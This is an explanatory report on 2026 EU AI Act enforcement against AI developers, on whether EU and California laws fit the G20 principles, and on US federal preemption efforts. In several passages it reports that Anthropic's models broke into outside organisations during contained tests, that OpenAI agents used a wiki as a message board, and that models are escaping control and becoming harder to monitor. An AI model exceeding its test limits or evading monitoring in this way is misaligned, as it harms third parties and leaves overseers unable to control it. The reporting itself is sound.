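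They should also have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, or found another way to comply. According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, X has accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Meta therefore has to show the AI Office in another way that it follows the law.

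#### Who received the requests

The Commission did not name the companies that received the August letters. According to Cornelißen, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, indicated that the letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were already in contact, so they may not have received letters in this first round.

In an interview published in October, Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent binding requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient, Constantin reports, citing Euronews.

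### Whether on-site audits began

A company that receives a written request decides how to describe itself. For example, if the AI Office asks whether a test environment can reach the internet, the developer might send a description and a diagram of the network. An auditor on site could instead try to connect, read the logs and ask the engineers what happened last month.

The threat of a fine discourages companies from lying, but a company can also be wrong about its own systems. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems. If the AI Office had asked about those tests beforehand, Anthropic might have given an honest answer that was wrong.

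Some of the confusion may come from loose wording. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article on the Ukrainian site Kurs, calls the requests the Commission's "first inspections" in its headline, but the text describes only written questions. Stan's August headline that the EU "can now inspect AI models" referred to a new power, not its use. AFP described the requests more accurately, as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

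By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. This testing was not an audit under the AI Act, which ENISA does not enforce. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model before the AI Office had any power to demand access.

The best evidence against the audit claim comes from the Commission itself. In early December, a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If officials had been inspecting AI laboratories since September, these two would have been the obvious places to start.

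That statement does not cover other companies or national authorities. An inspector in one of the 27 countries could have visited a business over a prohibited practice without publicity. Such a visit would be ordinary market surveillance, not the round of audits that the claim describes.

The AI Office seems to be preparing for closer examination. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The term suggests that evaluators would work inside a developer. The office has also published a workshop report on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

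### From September to December

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. Cornelißen notes that Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

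The Commission became blunter on 11 September, when Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Even a restriction could disrupt businesses in Europe that build products on these models, and Cornelißen advised them to make it easy to switch models.

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission. The next month the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, as Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

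Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. An investigation could lead to a fine, but opening one would not mean the Commission had found a violation.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test

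A formal case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' models attacked outsiders during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) focuses on whether the exemption applies.

The Commission could rely on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. On this reading, a company that sells advanced models in the EU must also manage the risks of developing them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

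The text supports both readings. Exempting every test would leave the word "development" in Article 55 with very little effect, but applying Article 55 to every experiment would make the exemption mean little for the largest companies. The Commission's case would be easier if it concerned a model already on sale in Europe when it escaped, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market.

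Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Court of Justice may have to decide whether she was right if the Commission fines either company over a test.

### Staff and expertise

The unit that enforces the rules on advanced models had 36 people when the powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Some months earlier, Agence Europe had reported that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 working on AI safety. The two reports may have counted different groups. Either way, the unit had roughly one person for each company that received a request in August, and its staff also had to read incident reports and plan evaluations.

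The AI Office has some outside help. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying the safety of AI systems, became its lead scientific adviser, and ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity. The Scientific Panel's members serve part-time, and most have academic jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was expanding the AI Office as enforcement began.

The AI Office can also learn about violations from outsiders. It has opened a complaint tool for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer could report, for example, that a developer skipped a promised test, which the Office might never learn through a written request.

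### Criticism from campaigners and companies

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to 高. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Civil society groups had already urged the Commission to use its new tools with confidence. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office would continue a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

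Dialogue has practical advantages for a small office. Companies may volunteer more information when they do not expect a fine, and the AI Office had built up these contacts during a year when it had no power to compel companies. But it still found the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, even though they were among the companies in closest contact with it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's early choices will affect whether companies treat the Code of Practice as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture.

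In November three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, and researchers including Stuart Russell signed an open letter to EU leaders. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, such as how much computation a company used. Written requests alone cannot verify this information, because providers respond with more declarations.

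In early September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for safety standards led by industry and overseen by governments (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). They said that practice in the field changes quickly and that shared standards could prevent a "race to the bottom". The companies do know their systems best, and detailed rules soon become outdated, but Anthropic made this argument weeks after admitting that its own test controls had failed.

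In her October interview, Virkkunen said that some of the companies' warnings about danger could be marketing, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also thought that competition was pushing some companies to release products before testing them enough.

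## Whether the EU and California rules conflict with the G20 principles

The Carolina Principles are not binding, so neither the AI Act nor any California law can violate them, but a law can still be more or less consistent with them. The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models, which critics who want lighter rules often target, are more consistent with the principles than the Act's rules on hiring and credit software.

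Two clauses in Part III of the G20 text are precise enough to test the EU and California rules against. In the first, ministers aim to apply each sector's existing rules to new technology "where appropriate". In the second, they aim to focus any new regulation on new problems that existing law "cannot adequately address", and to fill gaps without duplicating existing protections.

For each law, the questions are therefore whether existing sector law already covers the harm and whether the problem is new. Whether the law creates a new regulator is also relevant because the White House wanted countries to avoid new AI oversight bodies, although neither clause mentions such bodies.

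### Dismissal by automated decision system

SB 947, which requires a human check before an employer dismisses someone mainly on a computer's recommendation, adds to existing California rules on automated decisions. The state's Civil Rights Council and privacy agency had already written regulations with duties on notice and on auditing tools for discriminatory effects, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*. (The same article wrongly reports that Newsom signed SB 7, the 2025 forerunner of SB 947.) CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a briefing for employers, describes the new duties as "layered on top of the existing regulations".

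When Newsom vetoed SB 7, he came close to applying the novelty clause a year before the ministers agreed on it. According to HR Dive, he wrote that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and failed to address misuse directly. He also found that it duplicated existing regulation, according to Fisher Phillips' *Employer Guide to California's New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026*. SB 947 addresses much of this criticism. It does not cover hiring or promotion, requires a notice only when the employer relied primarily on the system, and lets that notice satisfy most similar state rules.

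The law also fills a gap. Discrimination law would already protect a woman if software gave her a low score because of her sex, but probably not if the software had mixed up her records with a colleague's, since California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason.

The novelty clause allows rules for new problems, and a dismissal that no person decided on is a newer problem than a manager's bad decision. An opponent could still reply that managers make the same mistakes as programs, and SB 947 is inconsistent in protecting workers only from the programs' mistakes. The Labor Commissioner, who already enforces the state's employment law, will also enforce SB 947.

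### Companion chatbots

No sector regulator is clearly responsible for companion chatbots. Therapists need a licence, but a licensing board would not regard a chatbot as practising therapy just because a 14-year-old treats it as a close friend. A California Senate committee's analysis of SB 1119 cites studies of the chatbots' addictive nature and several incidents in which users harmed or killed themselves.

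Addictive design and self-harm are old problems, and families can sue over an injury under ordinary law. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, SB 243, the state's 2025 chatbot law, already requires operators to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and it lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A lawsuit comes after the injury, but SB 1119 adds a yearly risk assessment and an outside audit, which could find a danger before a child is hurt.

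The timing of California's second chatbot law is hard to reconcile with the ministers' call for stable and "evidence-based" regulation. It was the second law on the same product in two years, and lawmakers wrote it before seeing any of the annual reports that SB 243 requires from operators, the first of which are not due until July 2027. Lawmakers could answer that they already had evidence of deaths and did not need to wait for the reports.

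SB 1119 adds oversight without creating an agency. Public prosecutors and families enforce it, the audit reports stay confidential, and starting in 2028 the attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

### The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models

The sector clause is little help with general-purpose models, because they don't belong to any one sector. The same model can draft a bank's letters, write a hospital's software and answer a chemistry student's questions. A banking regulator can supervise the letters, but it has no reason to check whether the model helps people make biological weapons or can escape a test environment. Criminal law can punish someone who builds a weapon, but it does not require the model's developer to test it beforehand.

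The duties on systemic risk therefore have the strongest claim to novelty of these rules. The Trump administration's own conduct supports that claim, because the government would have little reason to review advanced models specially if existing law dealt with them adequately. The administration's framework for reviewing some of these models before release is voluntary and may give officials access for up to 30 days, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it."

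The case for the Act's other duties on models is weaker. The EU had copyright law long before the AI Act, and the duty to adopt a copyright policy mainly requires a provider to show how it will obey that law. Two sets of rules also apply to some products. OpenAI must now meet strict duties for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, so it answers to the Commission under both Acts.

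The AI Office looks much like the kind of body the White House opposed. Its staff and powers are new, although it is not a separate agency.

### The AI Act's high-risk rules

Many laws already governed hiring, credit and policing before AI. An EU employer that rejects women because of their sex breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a program reads the applications. EU data protection law gives people some protection against decisions that a computer makes alone. A medical device that uses AI already has to meet the safety rules for medical devices.

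The argument for the new rules is that the harm is already illegal but often goes undetected. A rejected applicant usually cannot find out how the software ranked her, so she cannot prove discrimination. Better records and human oversight would help her, and the word "adequately" allows for such rules.

But the high-risk rules apply to most systems in the listed categories, whether or not existing law had failed there. A legislature that followed the novelty clause closely would first look for where existing law had failed and then write narrower rules for those failures.

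These rules fit the sector clause in one respect, because the Act sorts systems by use and leaves much of the checking to bodies that know the field, such as financial supervisors for banks' credit-scoring systems. Member states must designate market surveillance authorities but can choose existing bodies. The rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody yet knows how much duplication they will cause.

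| Rule | Does existing sector law cover the harm? | Is the problem new? | New regulator? | Fit with the two clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947, dismissal by automated system | Partly; it covers discrimination but not simple errors | Partly | No | Fairly good, with some overlap |
| SB 1119, companion chatbots | Partly, through SB 243 and lawsuits after an injury | Mostly | No, though auditors and the attorney general get new work | Good, but early |
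| AI Act, general-purpose models | Not for systemic risk; partly for copyright | Yes for systemic risk | Yes, the AI Office | Good for systemic risk, weaker for the rest |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly | Partly | Not necessarily | Weak |

### The case that the rules are compatible

The novelty clause is about "any new regulation". The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so by the time the ministers met, it was part of the existing law they wanted governments to rely on. Virkkunen reasoned similarly in June, saying that the Act already covered AI agents because it is technology-neutral, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Applying the Act to AI agents, without drafting a separate law for them, is close to what the Principles recommend.

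The timing of California's laws makes them easier to accuse of conflicting with the Principles than the EU's. Newsom signed SB 947 and SB 1119 after the meeting, so they are clearly new regulation. But California never agreed to the Principles.

The preamble's lines on flexibility and national sovereignty also helped the EU, Germany, France and Italy join the consensus while the Commission was enforcing the AI Act. So did its statement that the Principles uphold members' "commitments to fundamental freedoms". European governments can connect that phrase with the Act's protection of fundamental rights, and American officials, who accuse the EU of censorship, can connect it with free speech.

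Virkkunen defended this position in Chapel Hill. She told Axios that the difference between the two sides was not "so like black and white", and that American safeguards often come "via court cases" but address very similar concerns. Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026), an AFP report, also reports her argument that US courts do some of the policing. Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, noted that she mentioned both the courts and state law, which would include California's.

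Some scholars partly agree with her. Joseph Dunne, a research professor at George Washington University, observed that the US and the EU built their AI policies on the same concerns about trust, safety and competition. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026), which summarises his remarks, says the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks and the AI Act "now rhyme more than they clash". Dunne added that Europe legislates to protect rights while America leaves matters to the market and the courts. This difference is large for companies, because nobody can fine them for ignoring a voluntary framework.

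Leaving matters to the courts isn't always the lighter option, though, because plaintiffs and judges may apply old laws to new technology in ways legislators didn't plan. Plaintiffs have brought many claims against companies under California's wiretapping law, some over activity on ordinary websites and apps. In August 2026 lawmakers passed SB 690 to limit these lawsuits, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026).

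If the principles' references to national circumstances and "where appropriate" allow for the AI Act, they would also allow for a much stricter law. Hardly any law would conflict with the principles on this reading, so the EU's acceptance of the text is poor evidence that it agrees with the United States about anything specific.

### The case that they conflict

Kratsios described the commitment more strictly than the text does. According to Rozen and Whittington, he told G20 officials that signatories had agreed to avoid writing entirely new AI regulations and to focus on rules for "novel" situations. Geo News reported that he also said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". On his account, the EU had already done roughly what signatories agreed to avoid, since the AI Act is a long statute about a single technology, with an office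 to supervise the models.

Remarks at the meeting encouraged the same conclusion. Officials and executives presented the United States as the model for other countries and contrasted it with what Curi called the EU's "heavier hand". Musk told the meeting that new things should be "default legal" and complained that in the EU they are "generally default illegal".

The Principles' wording supports this reading less than the speeches do. The ministers did not agree to avoid "entirely new" regulations or to do without new oversight bodies. The U.S. Department of Commerce summarised the Principles as a call to invest in research, strengthen commercialisation and "enable trusted technology adoption and deployment", and did not mention limits on new law. Fox News reported that Kratsios had also told a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Montréal that "complete de-regulation" would not bring the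 full benefits of AI.

Musk's phrase does not describe the AI Act accurately either. The Act bans a short list of practices and lets most AI systems go on sale without approval. National authorities enforce much of it under the EU's existing market surveillance regulation, so the EU treated AI as at least partly like earlier products.

Less prominent passages better support the view that the rules conflict with the principles. One sets out the aim of avoiding duplication, which the high-risk rules meet poorly. In another, from the ministerial statement, the G20 ministers affirm that technical standards and regulations should avoid "unnecessary obstacles to international trade". If an American developer had to prepare documents for the AI Act that no other market requires, it could call them an unnecessary obstacle. The Commission would reply that they are necessary for safety.

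World Trade Organization rules already contain a similar obligation on technical regulations. That obligation is binding and allows for safety, so the G20 sentence adds political weight at most.

Judging by the wording of the G20 principles alone, the case that the EU and California rules are compatible with them is stronger than the case that they conflict, except for the high-risk rules. The EU's laws conflict more with what American officials wanted the principles to mean than with the text itself.

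### How a non-binding text can matter

On the day the meeting opened, Stan argued that governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home, and that such language is harder to undo than a summit speech. This seems right, but the effect depends on how clear the language is, and most sentences in the Principles have a qualification that the other side can quote.

In trade talks, an American negotiator could cite the G20 aim of avoiding duplication and ask why banks need the AI Act's rules on credit scoring as well as existing law. Because the EU accepted that aim in Chapel Hill, the question would carry more weight, and the American could raise it without seeming to attack European law from outside. The European negotiator could cite the lines on national sovereignty in reply, and quoting the text would not settle the argument for either side.

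The text may matter more inside the EU, where some politicians and companies already want looser rules. Virkkunen told Axios that the EU should become "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses. The Principles did not cause the delay to the high-risk rules, because the Commission proposed the delay ten months before the meeting. But they could support later efforts to loosen the rules. For example, a member of the European Parliament who wanted to shorten the list of high-risk uses could cite the ministers' aim to consider the opportunity cost of delayed adoption.

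One example for that side is Apple, which had decided by June 2026 not to release its Siri AI product in the EU. Virkkunen said this was the company's "own decision" and that nothing in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, prevented a release. Even if she was right, Europeans were going without a product that people elsewhere could use, which is the kind of drawback the ministers had in mind. The example is weak evidence about the AI Act, because the dispute was over a different law.

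Countries that have not yet legislated have the most freedom to follow the Principles, because they have no statute to defend. A finance ministry that did not want to pay for an AI regulator could cite the sector clause and propose that health, banking and transport regulators handle AI. This works only if those regulators exist and have staff who understand the technology. A weak banking supervisor, for example, might do little to enforce existing rules when banks use AI.

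The EU is also looking for countries that will follow its approach. In June, Virkkunen was about to travel to São Paulo to sign an agreement with Brazil, a G20 member, covering areas such as connectivity and data. She said the EU was gaining influence in the region among countries that shared its support for open markets, secure technologies and a rules-based order. Such agreements let the EU promote its rules directly, but the United States can cite the G20 principles, which Brazil and the EU both accepted.

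### American pressure on EU rules

The best-documented disputes have been about the EU's online platform and competition laws. AI has come up mainly in connection with products those laws cover, so these disputes are indirect evidence of how the United States might treat the AI Act.

Digital Watch's *EU refuses to soften tech laws for Trump trade deal* reports that Virkkunen welcomed a temporary pause in US tariffs but ruled out dismantling the EU's digital rules to secure a trade deal with Trump. She was referring to digital rules in general and did not single out AI.

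In January 2026, the Commission was collecting evidence about the social network X and its chatbot, Grok, under the DSA. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of global annual turnover, twice the percentage that the AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models. Euronews (2026) reported that the US government had repeatedly called EU action against American technology companies "discriminatory" and "unjustified".

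In December 2025, the Trump administration denied visas to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and to other Europeans involved in EU efforts against online hate speech and disinformation. The denials were not about AI, but they showed that the administration would punish individuals over digital rules it disliked.

Virkkunen replied that American companies doing business in Europe have to follow the rules, as Asian and European companies do. This is a good answer to the charge that the law itself discriminates, but it won't satisfy American officials who look at the results. Many of the largest technology companies are American, so even a neutral rule will often burden them.

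The AI Act could soon cause a dispute of its own. If the Commission opens the formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that it was preparing in early December, American officials could quote the G20 text to defend the two prominent American companies. The text would not help them much, because the investigations would be about AI models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and few problems better fit the phrase "novel considerations".

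## How Washington could override California's laws

The Carolina Principles cannot override a California law. The US Constitution, acts of Congress and treaties override conflicting state laws. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and an act of Congress must pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature. The Trump administration agreed to the G20 principles in Chapel Hill, but Congress never voted on them.

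A president can't make up for the missing vote by instructing the states to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The United States had ratified the treaties behind that judgment, but Congress had not made the obligation part of domestic law. The case for the Principles is much weaker, because members accepted no legal obligation.

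The administration's best precedent would be *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, because the law interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other governments. Those agreements set up a specific way to settle claims, whereas the Principles contain nothing that specific.

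Washington therefore needs an act of Congress, a successful lawsuit or conditions on federal money.

### Preemption by Congress

Congress can override state laws most directly by listing in a statute what states may no longer regulate. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airline prices, routes and services.

Even without a preemption clause from Congress, courts can also find a state law preempted if a company cannot obey both it and federal law, if it frustrates the purpose of the federal law, or if federal rules are so extensive that they leave states no room to regulate. These grounds offer little basis for challenging SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, because Congress has not passed a comparable law on frontier AI.

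Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were promoting similar language again that November. That language did not pass either, and President Trump turned to an executive order the next month.

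### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies but does not cancel state laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote days later that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

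The order's best-known part was an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026 with a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

The task force needs a court order to block a state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes the expected sequence: the Commerce Department refers a state law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction.

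Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on 9 April to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect on 30 June, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. This appears to have been the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

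The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The law required AI companies to prevent unintentional unequal effects based on traits such as race and sex, but exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

No court ruled on the argument, so the case gives other states little idea of how a court would treat their laws. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement law on 14 May. EPIC said it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but efforts to amend the law were already under way.

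The Commerce Department was to review state AI laws and identify "onerous" ones for the task force. It was due to publish the results by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), but there is no sign that it did. The Justice Department could act in Colorado anyway because Trump had singled out that state's law in the order. California still does not know which of its laws the administration considers onerous.

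Another part of the order concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement, which described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and a court would still have to agree with that reading. At the end of November Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal.

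Trump's advisers had to propose a federal law. The White House published its framework for the law on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

The order had little visible effect on state legislatures. In June, six months after Trump signed it, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

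### Conditions on federal money

Trump's order also made states with onerous AI laws ineligible for some money from BEAD, the federal programme for expanding broadband. The condition covers "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid for its networks. A state that keeps such a law could still build its networks but lose money for other projects.

Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but they must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because the condition was related to road safety. The connection between broadband funding and a state law on AI audits, for example, is much looser. Congress also did not write the AI condition, so a state could argue that the president had no authority to add it.

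California's legislature authorised up to $25 million for legal fights with the federal government, and the California Department of Justice had received $19.2 million by August 2026, according to the department's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report* (2026). The department has won injunctions in cases over federal money that the administration froze or tied to state policy. Those cases were not about AI laws, but they suggest that California would sue over a threatened grant rather than repeal a law to keep it.

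Broadband Breakfast described the BEAD condition almost a year after the order and named no state that had lost money because of it. The threat could still influence a poorer state considering its first AI law.

### Lawsuits against California's AI laws

In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. He ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and that AB 2839 violated freedom of speech.

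xAI brought the main known case against a California law on AI developers. On 29 December 2025 it sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a law requiring companies to disclose information about the data they use to train generative AI. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that forced disclosure was unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It wanted the court to block enforcement of the law, which was to take effect in January.

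The status of xAI's case in December 2026 is unclear. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026) links to an entry titled "xAI v. Bonta: California AI Transparency Law Upheld", but gives no court or date. This is weak evidence, and "upheld" could mean either a final judgment or a judge's refusal to suspend the law while the case continued.

SB 53 also forces companies to publish information, so a developer could bring a similar claim against it. The trade secrets argument would be weaker there, because SB 53 lets companies remove secrets from their published documents. A developer could still object that the state was forcing it to discuss catastrophic risks in public.

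A challenge based on interstate commerce would be harder to win. Courts strike down state laws that favour local businesses or that place a burden on trade between states clearly exceeding their local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and several of the largest are in the state.

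SB 503, which addresses bias in clinical decision tools, may be the law Newsom signed in September 2026 that is most vulnerable to the argument the Justice Department made in Colorado. California could answer that a biased tool makes medical mistakes and that correcting the bias makes its output more accurate.

No Justice Department lawsuit against a California AI law was publicly known by early December. Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

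### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed several very different AI laws in 2026.

| Proposal | Date | Main content | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARDRAILS Act (Murphy, Schatz) | Late March | Repeals Trump's December order | Protects states from losing federal funds |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | 4 June, draft | Frontier safety, workforce, cybersecurity and other subjects | Suspends state laws on AI development for three years |
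| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | 23 July | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders for frontier models | Blocks state rules in three areas of frontier safety |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Mid-September | Duty of care, and a power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Schatz, Warner) | 24 September | A permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Unclear |

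The House proposals have support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that AI policy will last only if both parties write it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Their first draft drew strong criticism for suspending state laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but thought it preempted state law so broadly that it would do more harm than good as written. Over the next seven weeks the sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced the revised bill as the FRONTIER Act.

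#### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act uses the same computation threshold as SB 53 and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. To count as a large developer under the Act, a company must have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. A well-funded start-up with modest sales could therefore be a large developer under the federal bill but not under SB 53, which requires more than $500 million in annual revenue.

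The federal duties would also be stricter. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would need an annual independent audit, which California does not require. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an independent organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

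The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only with new findings. California has no comparable power under SB 53. If a developer discovered that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the state could use that law to demand a report but not to suspend the model.

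#### Which California laws it would displace

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law it would affect. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the section covers laws already in force, but the office's mention of SB 53 suggests that the sponsors meant to include them.

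SB 53's safety frameworks and incident reports clearly fall within these areas. Its whistleblower protections might remain in force, since they mainly concern how a company treats its employees. AB 1405 is harder to classify because it regulates auditors rather than developers.

If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, most of the other 2026 laws that Newsom signed would probably remain in force. The bill preserves laws that protect minors, which should cover SB 1119 on companion chatbots. It also preserves rules for people and businesses that use AI, such as SB 947's limits on dismissing workers.

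### Washington in late September

Several of these efforts were in progress while Newsom was deciding on California's bills. On 14 September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the Senate negotiators' draft combined much tougher federal controls with an override of state laws. Those controls were close to the opposite of the lighter rules the United States had urged on other governments at the G20 two weeks earlier, although the draft came from senators rather than the White House.

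Congress was far from passing any AI legislation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A week later, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced their bill for a permanent AI Safety Board that would set enforceable standards. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 per violation per day, and the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote as of 8 October.

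On 29 September, the day before Newsom's deadline, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with AI executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent auditor to check them, and create a board committee to consider the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

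Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, so a company that complied with it would still have to follow SB 53. He also said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the arrangement, and that he would name someone to oversee it.

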